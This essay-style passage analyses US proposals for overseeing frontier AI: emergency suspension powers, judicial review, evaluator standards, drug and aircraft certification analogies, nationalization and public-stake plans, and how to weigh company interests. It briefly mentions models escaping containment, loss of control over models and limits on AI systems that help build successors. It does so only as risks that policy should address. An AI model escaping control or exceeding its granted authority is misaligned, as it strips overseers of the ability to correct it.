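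The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgment that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A longer order would need written findings and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made new ones. The company could demand a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, but in most cases it couldn't go to court until the order became final. A developer might therefore lose six weeks of sales before a judge looked at the evidence, which would be a serious loss if Ball is right that a frontier model makes most of its money in its first few months.

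The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion in property, in a single incident. Companies would have to report much smaller events, such as the theft of a model or a loss of control over one, within 72 hours. *Congress moves at tech pace* observes that the government would learn of many incidents but could act only on large ones. None of the incidents that companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 appears to have caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Officials could act on a risk before a catastrophe happened, but they would have to argue that a small incident showed the danger of a large one.

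The bill would also bar all federal officials, including the president, from restricting a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk by any other route. If this had been law in June, the Commerce Department would probably have had to explain in writing why it was restricting Mythos and Fable 5, though it might have avoided the rule by giving a different reason, such as foreign access.

The SAFE AI Act's sponsors have so far given fewer details. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises "targeted emergency authority" over dangerous models. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that a phrase like "serious and immediate danger" leaves an official to decide under pressure what evidence counts. The Senate draft would add a duty of care, requiring developers to design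 their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Stan reported that senators hadn't decided how much power the government would get.

The FRONTIER Act has the clearest penalties. A developer that broke the reporting or evaluation rules could owe up to $1 million per violation for each day it continued. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years. At the maximum rate, 45 days of defiance would cost $450 million, which a company in a close race might be willing to pay, so the threat of prison probably matters more than the fine. The SAFE AI Act outline also includes civil penalties. Public debate over the Senate and Anthropic drafts has been mostly about testing and blocking rather than fines.

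Bureau of AI reports that Trahan's revision would add penalties for near misses. Those penalties could lead companies to look less hard for near misses. In aviation, by contrast, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA system can usually avoid a penalty from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

Even supporters of oversight disagree about how federal law should treat state laws. The July FRONTIER Act would override state laws on fewer subjects than the House draft that Roll Call described in June, but without that draft's three-year limit. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois safety laws among those the act would override.

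The narrower wording won the support of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, according to the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. It didn't satisfy Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also faulted the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. Bureau of AI describes the November revision as a federal floor, which normally means states may set stricter rules. California may seek to do so, since a set of state recommendations published on November 18 includes a power to order an immediate shutdown.

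### Anthropic's draft and its critics

Anthropic's draft resembles the FRONTIER Act in outline. It uses the same thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion and would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside evaluation. The biggest difference is that under Anthropic's draft, only the Commerce Department could act to stop a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge first.

Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how an order would hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, objected that nothing requires the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. He thought the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop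 than it is under existing law.

Under the draft, evaluators need no license and don't have to meet any government standard. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Commerce Department couldn't correct this later by setting standards, and states couldn't fill the gap either. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes independent AI audits, said that a law overriding state safety rules should at least create a federal system that can change over time. According to Capitol Releases, she had called the FRONTIER Act "the strongest ai safety proposal to date", although she wanted improvements.

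Anthropic first defended the draft, and a spokesperson said it contained "sensible policies" that the company had openly supported since June. After several days of criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December that congressional offices had asked for the text, that he hadn't read it and that his team had gone beyond its task.

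Anthropic had good reason to want protection from arbitrary orders after its experience in June. Going to a judge first isn't unusual either, since federal antitrust officials must do so to stop a merger. But the FRONTIER Act already offers written reasons, a hearing, time limits and an appeal. The additional protections in Anthropic's draft mostly make the government's case harder to win, and the draft does little to offset this with stricter evaluators. Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and AI systems that automate AI research.

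### The comparison with drug approval

Some people want to go further than any of these bills and treat powerful AI like a new drug, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to approve before a company can sell it. The lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a similar agency for algorithms in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017).

The FDA leaves most of the testing to the manufacturer. The company usually tests a drug on animals and then applies to begin human trials, which it may start after 30 days unless the agency objects. Trials normally move through three phases, from a few dozen people to hundreds or thousands. FDA reviewers then examine the data and can inspect the sites where it was collected. The company has to show that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks, so a drug with unclear evidence stays off the market.

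American drug law used to be closer to the proposals now in Congress. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed more than 100 people, Congress required companies to submit safety evidence. But a company could begin selling a drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In 1960, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey received an application for the sedative thalidomide. She repeatedly told the manufacturer that its evidence was incomplete, which stopped the application from taking effect. Meanwhile, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children. Congress ended automatic approval in 1962 and required companies to prove that new drugs worked.

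Kelsey's success shows that a power to block can work, but it depended on one reviewer's willingness to keep refusing an impatient company. Licensing removes the need for such persistence, but it can keep good drugs from patients. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, although other researchers have disputed how much of the fall it caused.

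The comparison with drug regulation is strongest on the burden of proof. A developer has the model, the test results and the staff, so it is better placed to show that the model is safe than an official is to show that it isn't. Drug trials also offer a pattern for gradual release. Anthropic voluntarily did something similar when it gave Mythos to selected organizations first.

Other parts of drug regulation fit AI badly. The FDA approves a particular substance for particular uses, while a general-purpose model has countless uses and its developer may change it every few weeks. Requiring a full review for each update would stop many improvements, including safety fixes. There is also no agreed test for a dangerous model comparable to a large clinical trial. An experimental drug can't harm people who never take it, but an AI model may reach computers outside the company while it is still being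 tested, so a license required only at release would come too late to prevent that.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Opponents of binding oversight expect regulatory capture to reduce official approval to little more than the company's own opinion. Their best example comes from aircraft certification, which is often used as a model for AI oversight.

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and placed them further forward, which changed how the plane handled. To compensate, it added software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down without a pilot's command. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty reading could activate it repeatedly. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

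The FAA had certified the MAX in 2017, but Boeing employees did much of the checking. Congress has long allowed the agency to delegate such work, and since 2009 Boeing had run a unit of its own staff who approved designs on the FAA's behalf. About 1,500 people worked in it, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 supervised them. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing.

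In September 2020 the Democratic majority of the House transportation committee published the results of an 18-month investigation, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*. It blamed Boeing's technical assumptions, Boeing's secrecy, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. In one simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and concluded that the result would have been catastrophic. Several Boeing employees with a duty to represent the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency.

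Boeing also had a financial reason to play down the software. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required pilots to train in a simulator, which made it costly to admit that the plane was very different from earlier 737s. Boeing got the FAA to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, but the officials who agreed didn't know that Boeing had made the system much more powerful. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the responding employees who did certification work for the FAA said they perceived undue pressure.

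Delegation doesn't fully explain the FAA's handling of the MAX, because the agency had all the legal power it needed to act sooner. After the first crash, its own analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA warned pilots but let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the MAX only after the second crash, when China, the European Union and others had already done so.

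Liability also failed, even though Boeing could pay for the damage. The crashes cost the company more than $20 billion, far more than a second sensor and extra training would have. Boeing seems to have misjudged the danger, and the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a company that doesn't expect an accident. Supporters of oversight can therefore draw the opposite lesson from the same case, that an independent engineer with the full test results might have noticed the danger Boeing's managers preferred not to see.

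Congress took roughly that view in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, which kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over it. The agency must now approve the individual employees who act for it, and each has an FAA adviser to consult. Manufacturers must disclose important safety information about systems like MCAS, and managers who interfere with certification staff can face personal fines. The law also restricts delegation for new safety-critical features until the FAA has examined the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

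The law didn't solve all of Boeing's problems. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a new 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it, though nobody died. By then the FAA had taken over the final safety sign-off on each new MAX from Boeing. In September 2025 it let Boeing do the sign-offs again, but only in alternate weeks.

Evaluators under the FRONTIER Act would be more independent than Boeing's certification staff, because they wouldn't work for the developer and would send their findings directly to the government. But officials would still need to be able to recognize a weak evaluation. The July bill would charge developers only enough to cover the cost of the registry, so Congress would have to find other money to hire people able to challenge the evaluators and the companies.

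## Public ownership or a state-run project

Some people doubt that officials can control a frontier developer from outside, however well Congress funds them, and want the state to own the technology. They disagree about the purpose of ownership. Some want a government project that can keep secrets from China and stop if the work becomes too dangerous. Others want a public service, run like a national laboratory or a water utility. Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, wants the public to own half of every large AI company, so that it gets half the gains and a vote on how the company behaves.

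### A government project for security

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known security argument for a state-run project. "No startup can handle superintelligence," he wrote in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, referring to AI that far exceeds people at almost any mental work. He expected some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. Yet Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* quotes him describing himself as "a big believer in the American private sector" who would almost never want the government heavily involved in an industry.

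Aschenbrenner made an exception because he thought private companies' security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing a model. He also thought competition would push the companies to neglect safety until they lost control of the AI they had built.

Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that American labs would leak their key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). That period ended in June 2026, and outsiders can't tell whether he was right, because neither spies nor companies are likely to announce a theft. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) concluded that Chinese agents had almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. But it also said a national project would be hard to set up and secure.

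The danger of theft is a good reason for the government to help guard AI companies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that keeping out a determined state may be impossible without government help. The danger of theft is a weaker reason for the government to own the companies, because a company with private shareholders can also work under strict secrecy rules, as Lockheed Martin does when it builds stealth aircraft.

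The better argument for a single project is that it would face less competition. Private companies fear that whoever slows down first will lose its place, but a national project could pause for six months with no American rival to take its customers. It would still have a Chinese rival, though, and officials who had created the project to beat China would find a pause hard to defend.

A secret project also makes sense only if rivals would struggle to reproduce what it keeps secret. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, asks which difficult step the United States could stop China from reproducing. One candidate is scaffolding, the software around a model that helps it carry out longer tasks, but the writer's startup had built an effective version with a few engineers in a few months. Advanced chips are much harder to copy, and the government already restricts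 their export without owning a chip factory.

A Senate bill would also have the government study nationalization. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) that September. It would set up a testing program in the Energy Department. If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the department would have to develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". The clause would let the department propose these options to Congress, but not take over a company.

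The bill would also grant more immediate powers. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations would have to join the program and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. A developer that refused could not legally release a model and would owe at least $1 million a day even if it didn't release one. But a developer that cooperated could release a model even if the tests went badly.

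### Safety inside a state project

Putting the government in charge of a dangerous technology doesn't make the technology safe. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features in case the government centralizes AI development, but takes no position on whether it should.

The most detailed proposal is meant to get bad news to the project's leaders quickly. Technical teams would report to them at fixed intervals, perhaps every three months, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities. They would also report each time they increased effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) by a set amount. AI companies' own policies offered a starting point for that amount. OpenAI's called for new tests each time effective compute doubled, Anthropic's each time it quadrupled, and Google DeepMind's each time it grew sixfold.

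For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system for urgent intelligence that American agencies have used since 1959. In its first year, it cut the time such intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with a decision could stay anonymous by having someone else argue their case.

Both technicians and leaders could call an emergency pause. The project would also stop at planned checkpoints until its staff had made a positive case that it was safe to continue. A board of technical experts would have the legal power to block the training of a new model. Auditors would examine how the project managed its risks. A team separate from the managers would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint, because people tend to judge their own work leniently.

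One group would follow foreign projects and plan for events such as a stolen model, a military threat or an attempt by insiders to seize power. Another would develop ways to check whether countries were obeying an agreement to limit AI, possibly with controls built into chips. The board would also limit the authority of AI systems that help develop their successors.

A regulator might demand most of these of a private company. A state project would need them at least as much, since the government would be both the developer and the authority responsible for public safety. The United States once gave both jobs to a single agency, the Atomic Energy Commission.

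### AI as a public service

In May 2026 the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett called for nationalizing parts of the AI industry, according to Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?* Khanna disagrees and thinks the state is better at regulating the industry than taking part in it. The most developed American proposal of this kind came in August from the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders.

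In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders propose a government takeover only if the companies fail financially. A frontier model costs a great deal to train, loses most of its value within months and competes with free models that are nearly as good. Schneier and Sanders argue that if investors give up on the two companies, the government should take them over because millions of people would still want their products.

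The new owner would split each company in two. The part that designs models would become something like a national laboratory, supervised by Congress. Local or regional bodies would own the data centers and sell computing the way a utility sells electricity, under rules that balanced customers' bills against the need to invest. The models would carry no advertising and be trained only on licensed data. Cooperation would also save money and energy, because rival companies would no longer each train a similar giant model.

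The companies' finances in 2026 only partly support this story. OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion that year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Anthropic, however, was heading for its first profitable quarter, with revenue running at almost $47 billion a year. A collapse could also leave the government with an asset that quickly loses value. A bankrupt carmaker's factories can still make cars, but a bankrupt AI company's best model may be out of date within a year, and replacing it costs billions.

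A government can also build its own model without taking over a private company. Swiss universities and a national supercomputing center released Apertus, a public language model, in 2025. Spain and Singapore also run public AI labs. *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, an earlier essay by Schneier and Nathan Sanders, calls this approach a public option. Private companies would stay in business but would have to offer something better than the public model to win customers.

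Apertus does well on openness and respect for copyright, but Schneier admits that it doesn't seriously compete with the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models. It's good evidence that public institutions can build a useful model, but not that they can build a frontier one. A public option is a remedy for high prices, advertising and secrecy, but it doesn't stop a private company from releasing something dangerous. A country could have one alongside any of the oversight laws now before Congress.

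### Seizure without payment

Spencer Ackerman, a journalist who covers national security, wants AI companies nationalized without waiting for a bankruptcy. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few very rich men shouldn't control. His main example is Anthropic's draft bill, which he describes as permission for a model to kill or seriously injure up to 50 people. That description is unfair, because 50 is the threshold at which officials could ask a judge to stop a model, and killing fewer people would still be illegal. But he's right that the company was proposing the threshold for its own regulator's emergency power.

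Many readers took the column as a call for a bailout. Ackerman (2026) replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the owners "should get nothing". A reader had told him about France, whose government paid heavily for the companies it nationalized in the early 1980s.

*How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, published in the newsletter Forever Wars, proposes using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put defense orders first. When AI companies come to Washington for help, the government would use the act to impose contracts at prices barely high enough to avoid confiscation. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a quieter method, in which officials might use the act to claim so much computing power for a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model, so the companies would lose their business even though they kept their shares. Lawyers dispute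 whether the act allows this without approval from Congress or the courts.

Ackerman concedes that the act may not support outright nationalization. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman couldn't seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. A year later Congress did not renew the part of the act that allowed the president to requisition property. Ackerman would like Congress to restore it, and he suggests adding justices to the Supreme Court if the present ones stand in the way. His plan needs a new Congress and a new Supreme Court, so it is a long-term political program, and he presents it that way.

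### Half the shares

Bernie Sanders proposes a more conventional method, a tax. He introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on June 18, 2026. A sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund that a government owns. The tax would require any company with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue to issue enough new shares to give the fund half of the total. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, and each existing owner's portion would shrink by half.

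The rule would apply separately to each class of shares, so founders couldn't keep control through shares with extra votes. It would cover data centers, chips and advanced robots as well as AI models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) therefore counted Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft among the companies affected. Companies that also have other businesses would have 90 days to separate those from AI, which would be very difficult for a company like Microsoft, which puts AI into most of its products.

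A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares. The president would choose four members from the Senate majority leader's lists and three from the House speaker's, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party. The commission would put as many representatives on each company's board as its votes allowed. Those representatives could favor workers, public safety or the environment over profit, and other shareholders couldn't sue them for it.

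Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, promised the government "equal representation" on each company's board. With half the directors, the government could block a merger, a budget or a new chief executive. It could block a model's release only if releases needed the board's approval, because a tied vote wouldn't stop a chief executive who could release models without it. *First, Do No Harm* (Abdul for Senate, 2026), the campaign plan of Michigan Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed, avoided ties by calling for democratic control of one seat more than half.

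Sanders also wants Americans to be able to slow AI down, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. But his bill would forbid the commission from using its votes in ways that coordinate competing companies' behavior. The clause is meant to prevent a government-run cartel. It would probably also prevent the commission from telling OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to pause at the same time, the kind of slowdown the companies' leaders have said they support.

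The commission might not stay independent for long, either. Under the bill, the president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* explains that the law protecting members of the Federal Trade Commission used the same wording. On June 29, eleven days after Sanders introduced his bill, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Congress can't restrict the president's power in this way, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently, but a commission inside the Treasury would have trouble claiming the same exception. The president could then probably fire commissioners for how they voted. The safety board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes might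 have the same weakness.

### OpenAI's 5%

President Trump said on June 5 that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters. Lichtenberg reports that Altman had been suggesting a government stake to officials for months, and that the Cato Institute counted roughly 20 companies in which the administration already had holdings. Anthropic was "sitting it out", according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026), although the company had earlier proposed a national fund with stakes in AI.

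In July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had offered the US government 5% of its shares. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) describes the offer as a donation to a public fund, to which other AI companies would contribute on similar terms. Neither the White House nor OpenAI had confirmed the details at that point.

| | Sanders bill | OpenAI's reported offer |
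|---|---|---|
| Stake | 50% of every large AI company | 5% of OpenAI, and perhaps of others |
| How the fund gets it | A compulsory tax, paid in new shares | A donation |
| Who votes the shares | The seven-member commission | Undecided |
| Estimated value | $7 trillion | $42.6 billion |
| Yearly payment per American, at 5% of value | About $1,000 | About $6 |

A 5% shareholder loses any vote in which the other owners agree. The government would have even less influence at OpenAI, where a nonprofit foundation with 26% of the shares has legal control. The government would receive 5% of any dividends and could sell its shares if their price rose, but it would have no power to delay a model.

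But a small stake can be powerful if it carries special rights. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the American government received a single "golden share", which lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters abroad. No one has reported that OpenAI offered a golden share, but one with a veto over releases would give the government more control over dangerous models than half the company's ordinary shares would.

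Even the income is uncertain, because companies that are losing money rarely pay dividends. The Sanders bill would allow yearly payments worth 5% of the fund but would bar any payment that required the fund to sell shares. At the fund's estimated value, the payments would come to $350 billion a year. To cover them, AI companies would have to start paying very large dividends, or the commission would have to choose to sell shares and gradually give up its votes.

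### A government that profits from AI

Schneier and Nathan Sanders share the senator's aims but reject his fund. A government that owned half of Nvidia would gain whenever Nvidia sold more chips, so it would have the same reason as other investors to remove regulations, overlook the mistreatment of workers and encourage people to use AI where it does more harm than good. They think AI billionaires are open to the idea because the billionaires expect favorable policies worth more than the shares they give up.

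A public stake big enough to influence the AI companies would also be big enough to give voters a reason to want light rules. If a strict safety law cut the companies' value by a tenth, each person's yearly payment under the Sanders bill would fall by about $100. A family of four would lose about $400 a year to a law protecting it from a disaster that might never happen. If the public owned only 5% of OpenAI, the same percentage fall would cost each person about 60 cents a year.

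Alaska shows how attached voters can become to such payments. The state has sent its residents a yearly share of its oil wealth since 1982. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the payment by about half to help close a budget gap, which badly damaged him politically. Mike Dunleavy won the next election after promising to restore the full amount.

Schneier uses the example of Norway, which has built the world's largest sovereign wealth fund from its oil income. He argues that owning large stakes in oil companies hasn't made those companies greener, and that depending on them has held the government back on climate policy. Norway's record is more mixed. It has taxed carbon emissions from its offshore oil and gas fields since 1991, even though the state owns most of Equinor, the largest producer there, but it has also kept opening new areas to drilling.

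Defenders of the Sanders bill could answer that it lists the commission's goals as worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency, and doesn't tell it to maximize returns. Those goals might keep the commissioners from putting returns first, but they wouldn't stop voters from pressing Congress for weaker laws.

Schneier would separate sharing AI's gains from controlling the companies. He would share the gains through taxes, such as Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed tax on the energy that data centers use, and use public AI to influence how companies behave. This reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it, because the federal government already takes 21% of corporate profits in tax and so loses money when a rule makes a company less profitable. But a general tax spreads the government's interest over the whole economy, while a fund that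 held only AI shares would tie it to a few companies whose share prices everyone could watch each day.

The R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* points out that Sanders also wants to ban new data centers until Congress passes laws to ensure AI is safe, which would shrink the $7 trillion he hopes to share out. This conflict between his two bills suggests that he, at least, would put control ahead of the money.

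### Cost, staff and speed

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation", usually the market price, when it takes private property for public use. OpenAI is valued at $852 billion, roughly what the United States spends on its military in a year. Buying half of the company would cost $426 billion, and the government would need more money to train models.

Each plan tries to avoid this expense in a different way. Sanders calls the transfer a tax, and courts don't ordinarily treat a tax as a taking. But Axios describes such stakes as unprecedented, and judges might decide that a demand for half of a company's shares is a taking even if it is called a tax. If they allowed it, existing shareholders would still bear the cost, including many ordinary people with retirement savings. OpenAI's donation avoids the legal problem because the company consents.

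Schneier and Nathan Sanders would have the government wait to buy the companies until they were cheap. The US government did something similar with General Motors. It took about 61% of the company in a 2009 bankruptcy and later sold the shares at a loss of more than $10 billion. This is the easiest route legally, but it works only if the companies fail, and a government worried about a dangerous model might need control while they were thriving.

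A government can take over a company's shares more easily than it can keep its staff. Schneier and Nathan Sanders would bring the highest salaries into line with the civil service and let unhappy researchers leave. Some of the best would probably go to a private rival or abroad, taking much of the company's value with them. The government could avoid civil-service wages by using contractors, which already run most of the Energy Department's national laboratories, including Los Alamos, and employ the scientists there. The Sanders bill has a similar problem on a smaller scale, since it would cap the pay of the commission's staff at less than $200,000 while they supervised some of the richest companies in the world.

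Critics also expect a state project to be slow, because officials must follow purchasing rules, justify their budgets and clear their staff for secret work. The Manhattan Project tested a bomb less than three years after the Army took charge, but it had wartime powers and almost no public scrutiny. But a single project could combine chips that competing companies now use separately. People who support nationalization because they think AI is moving too fast may not mind a delay, though it should be a much bigger concern for those who want to beat China.

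### How China controls its AI companies

Private companies, rather than the state, built most of China's best-known AI models. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Alibaba's shares trade in New York. The government still steers these companies. Since 2023, a company offering a chatbot to the Chinese public has had to register it and submit it to a security assessment. Officials can also influence which chips companies buy, and state funds invest in startups.

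The Chinese government also uses small stakes with special rights. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to name one of its three directors. That gave the state much more influence than the 5% stake OpenAI has reportedly offered would give Washington.

China's Communist government controls AI without owning most of it, so the United States may not need to nationalize its companies to control them. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American leaders under close state supervision, which doesn't seem to have ruined them. But much of that supervision concerns political content, so it is weaker evidence about how to prevent accidents.

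Supporters of nationalization can reply that Beijing's methods wouldn't work well in the United States. A Chinese company that refuses an informal request has little hope of protection from an independent court, while an American company can sue and may win. American officials therefore need clear legal powers to get the control that Chinese officials can get by asking. A law that let American officials block a dangerous release would provide the most important of those powers and cost the government far less than buying OpenAI.

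## Whether a company's interest should count as a reason

Almost any form of public control would cost AI companies money or limit their freedom, so they have a reason to object. Suppose one says a 30-day government review before each release would hurt its business and slow American AI.

The company's interest could matter in three ways. Its lost income might count as a cost of the review, like anyone else's loss. The money at stake might make its claims about the review less believable. It might also help predict how the company would treat the reviewers. People often confuse these points. "They would say that" is a fair comment on how far to trust the company, but it doesn't show that the review is a good idea.

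### Counting the company's losses

Cost-benefit analysis, which US agencies use to judge major rules, adds up the gains and losses to everyone a rule affects, including shareholders, staff and customers. If a review delayed a useful model by a month, the analysis would include both the company's lost profit and the customers' loss of a month's use. Sales that simply moved to an equally good competitor would mostly cancel out, because the competitor would gain what the company lost. A rule that costs one company $1 billion may therefore cost the country much less.

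Owners sometimes also have a right to compensation under the Fifth Amendment, but courts rarely apply it to safety rules. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), a brewery had lost about three-quarters of its value when Kansas banned alcohol. The Supreme Court ruled that the state owed the brewer nothing, because it had stopped a use of property that it considered harmful and hadn't taken the property for itself. Courts now look more closely at rules that destroy nearly all of a property's value, but an AI company that had to withdraw a dangerous model would still have a weak claim.

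Some gains may deserve no weight at all. "Laundering Preferences", a 1986 essay by the philosopher Robert Goodin reprinted in his *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy* (1995), takes up an old problem for utilitarians, who judge policies by how much they benefit everyone concerned. If officials only add up satisfaction, a sadist's pleasure counts in the same way as a starving person's pleasure in a meal. The usual remedy is to give people rights, which rule out certain results however many people want them. Goodin would exclude some desires before anything is added up. He tries to justify this by what people themselves want rather than by an outside moral code.

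One justification for disregarding some wishes comes from the economist John Harsanyi. He argued that officials count people's wishes out of sympathy for them, and that sympathy can't oblige anyone to help a sadist cause suffering, even if a great many sadists would enjoy it.

Unlike a sadist, a developer that skips a safety test wants to save money and would much prefer that nobody got hurt. Another of Goodin's justifications, reciprocal forbearance, fits this case better. People agree to give up chances to gain at one another's expense, as long as everyone else does the same. An investor in an AI company wouldn't want a laboratory next door to save money by keeping smallpox in an ordinary refrigerator. So the investor can't reasonably ask the public to count what the company saves by putting strangers at risk of a catastrophe, though the profit from selling a useful model would still count.

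This argument can go too far. Every driver puts pedestrians at some risk, and nobody concludes that the benefits of driving are worthless. But most people travel by road, and drivers impose similar risks on one another. A handful of AI developers may impose a risk on billions of people who own none of their shares, although many of those people use the models. Goodin's essay doesn't settle how much the developers' gain should count.

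Whether a company's interest counts as a reason hardly affects the decision if the possible harm is large enough. Anthropic's yearly revenue is almost $47 billion, so it would lose about $4 billion if a 30-day delay cost it a whole month's sales. The actual loss would be smaller, because customers would keep paying for older models. But if a catastrophe would do $5 trillion in harm, even a $4 billion loss would be worth it if the delay lowered the probability by at least 0.08 percentage points, or 1 in 1,250.

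The result is very different for a smaller disaster, such as one that just reached the FRONTIER Act's threshold of $1 billion in damage. A delay that cost $4 billion wouldn't be worthwhile even if it were certain to prevent that disaster, but nothing else. So a company's losses are a good reason to object to heavy controls on moderate risks.

A company's interests also matter for how a government introduces control and who pays for it. Congress could give companies a year to adapt, or use taxes to pay the evaluators. It could also compensate a company if an emergency order turned out to be based on a mistake. Compensation might become expensive, but it would give officials a reason to check their evidence before taking a product off the market.

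### Arguments and testimony

Scientific American's *Character Attacks* gives the example of a patient who ignores advice to lose weight because the doctor is fat. The doctor's weight has nothing to do with whether the advice is right. Rejecting an argument because of who makes it is the ad hominem fallacy.

But suppose a doctor recommends an operation at a clinic she owns, and gives no reason except her own judgment. The patient would be wise to get a second opinion. The philosopher David Hitchcock explains in *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?* that someone who doubts a claim made on another person's say-so is responding to a statement, not to an argument. Listeners can examine the reasons in an argument for themselves, but they have to rely on the speaker when all they have is testimony, so it matters whether the speaker is reliable.

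Anyone can examine an AI company's argument that a review would let China catch up, but outsiders have to take the company's word when it says its private tests found no serious danger. An independent audit gives them other evidence, and a legislator can ask for one without accusing the company of lying.

Douglas Walton, a philosopher who studied everyday arguments, thought people should test expert opinion by asking critical questions, such as whether the expert knows the field and is trustworthy, whether other experts agree, and what evidence supports the opinion. A financial interest bears on trustworthiness, but an expert with a stake in the answer may still have excellent evidence.

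Walton also thought that an argument should suit the kind of conversation it belongs to. A company's lobbyist is free to argue one side, as a lawyer does in court, but legislators who depend on the company's expertise may mistake the lobbyist's case for neutral advice.

### How much to discount a company's word

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability, can be used to calculate the discount. The discount depends on how much more likely the company is to make a statement when the statement is true than when it is false. The numbers below are invented.

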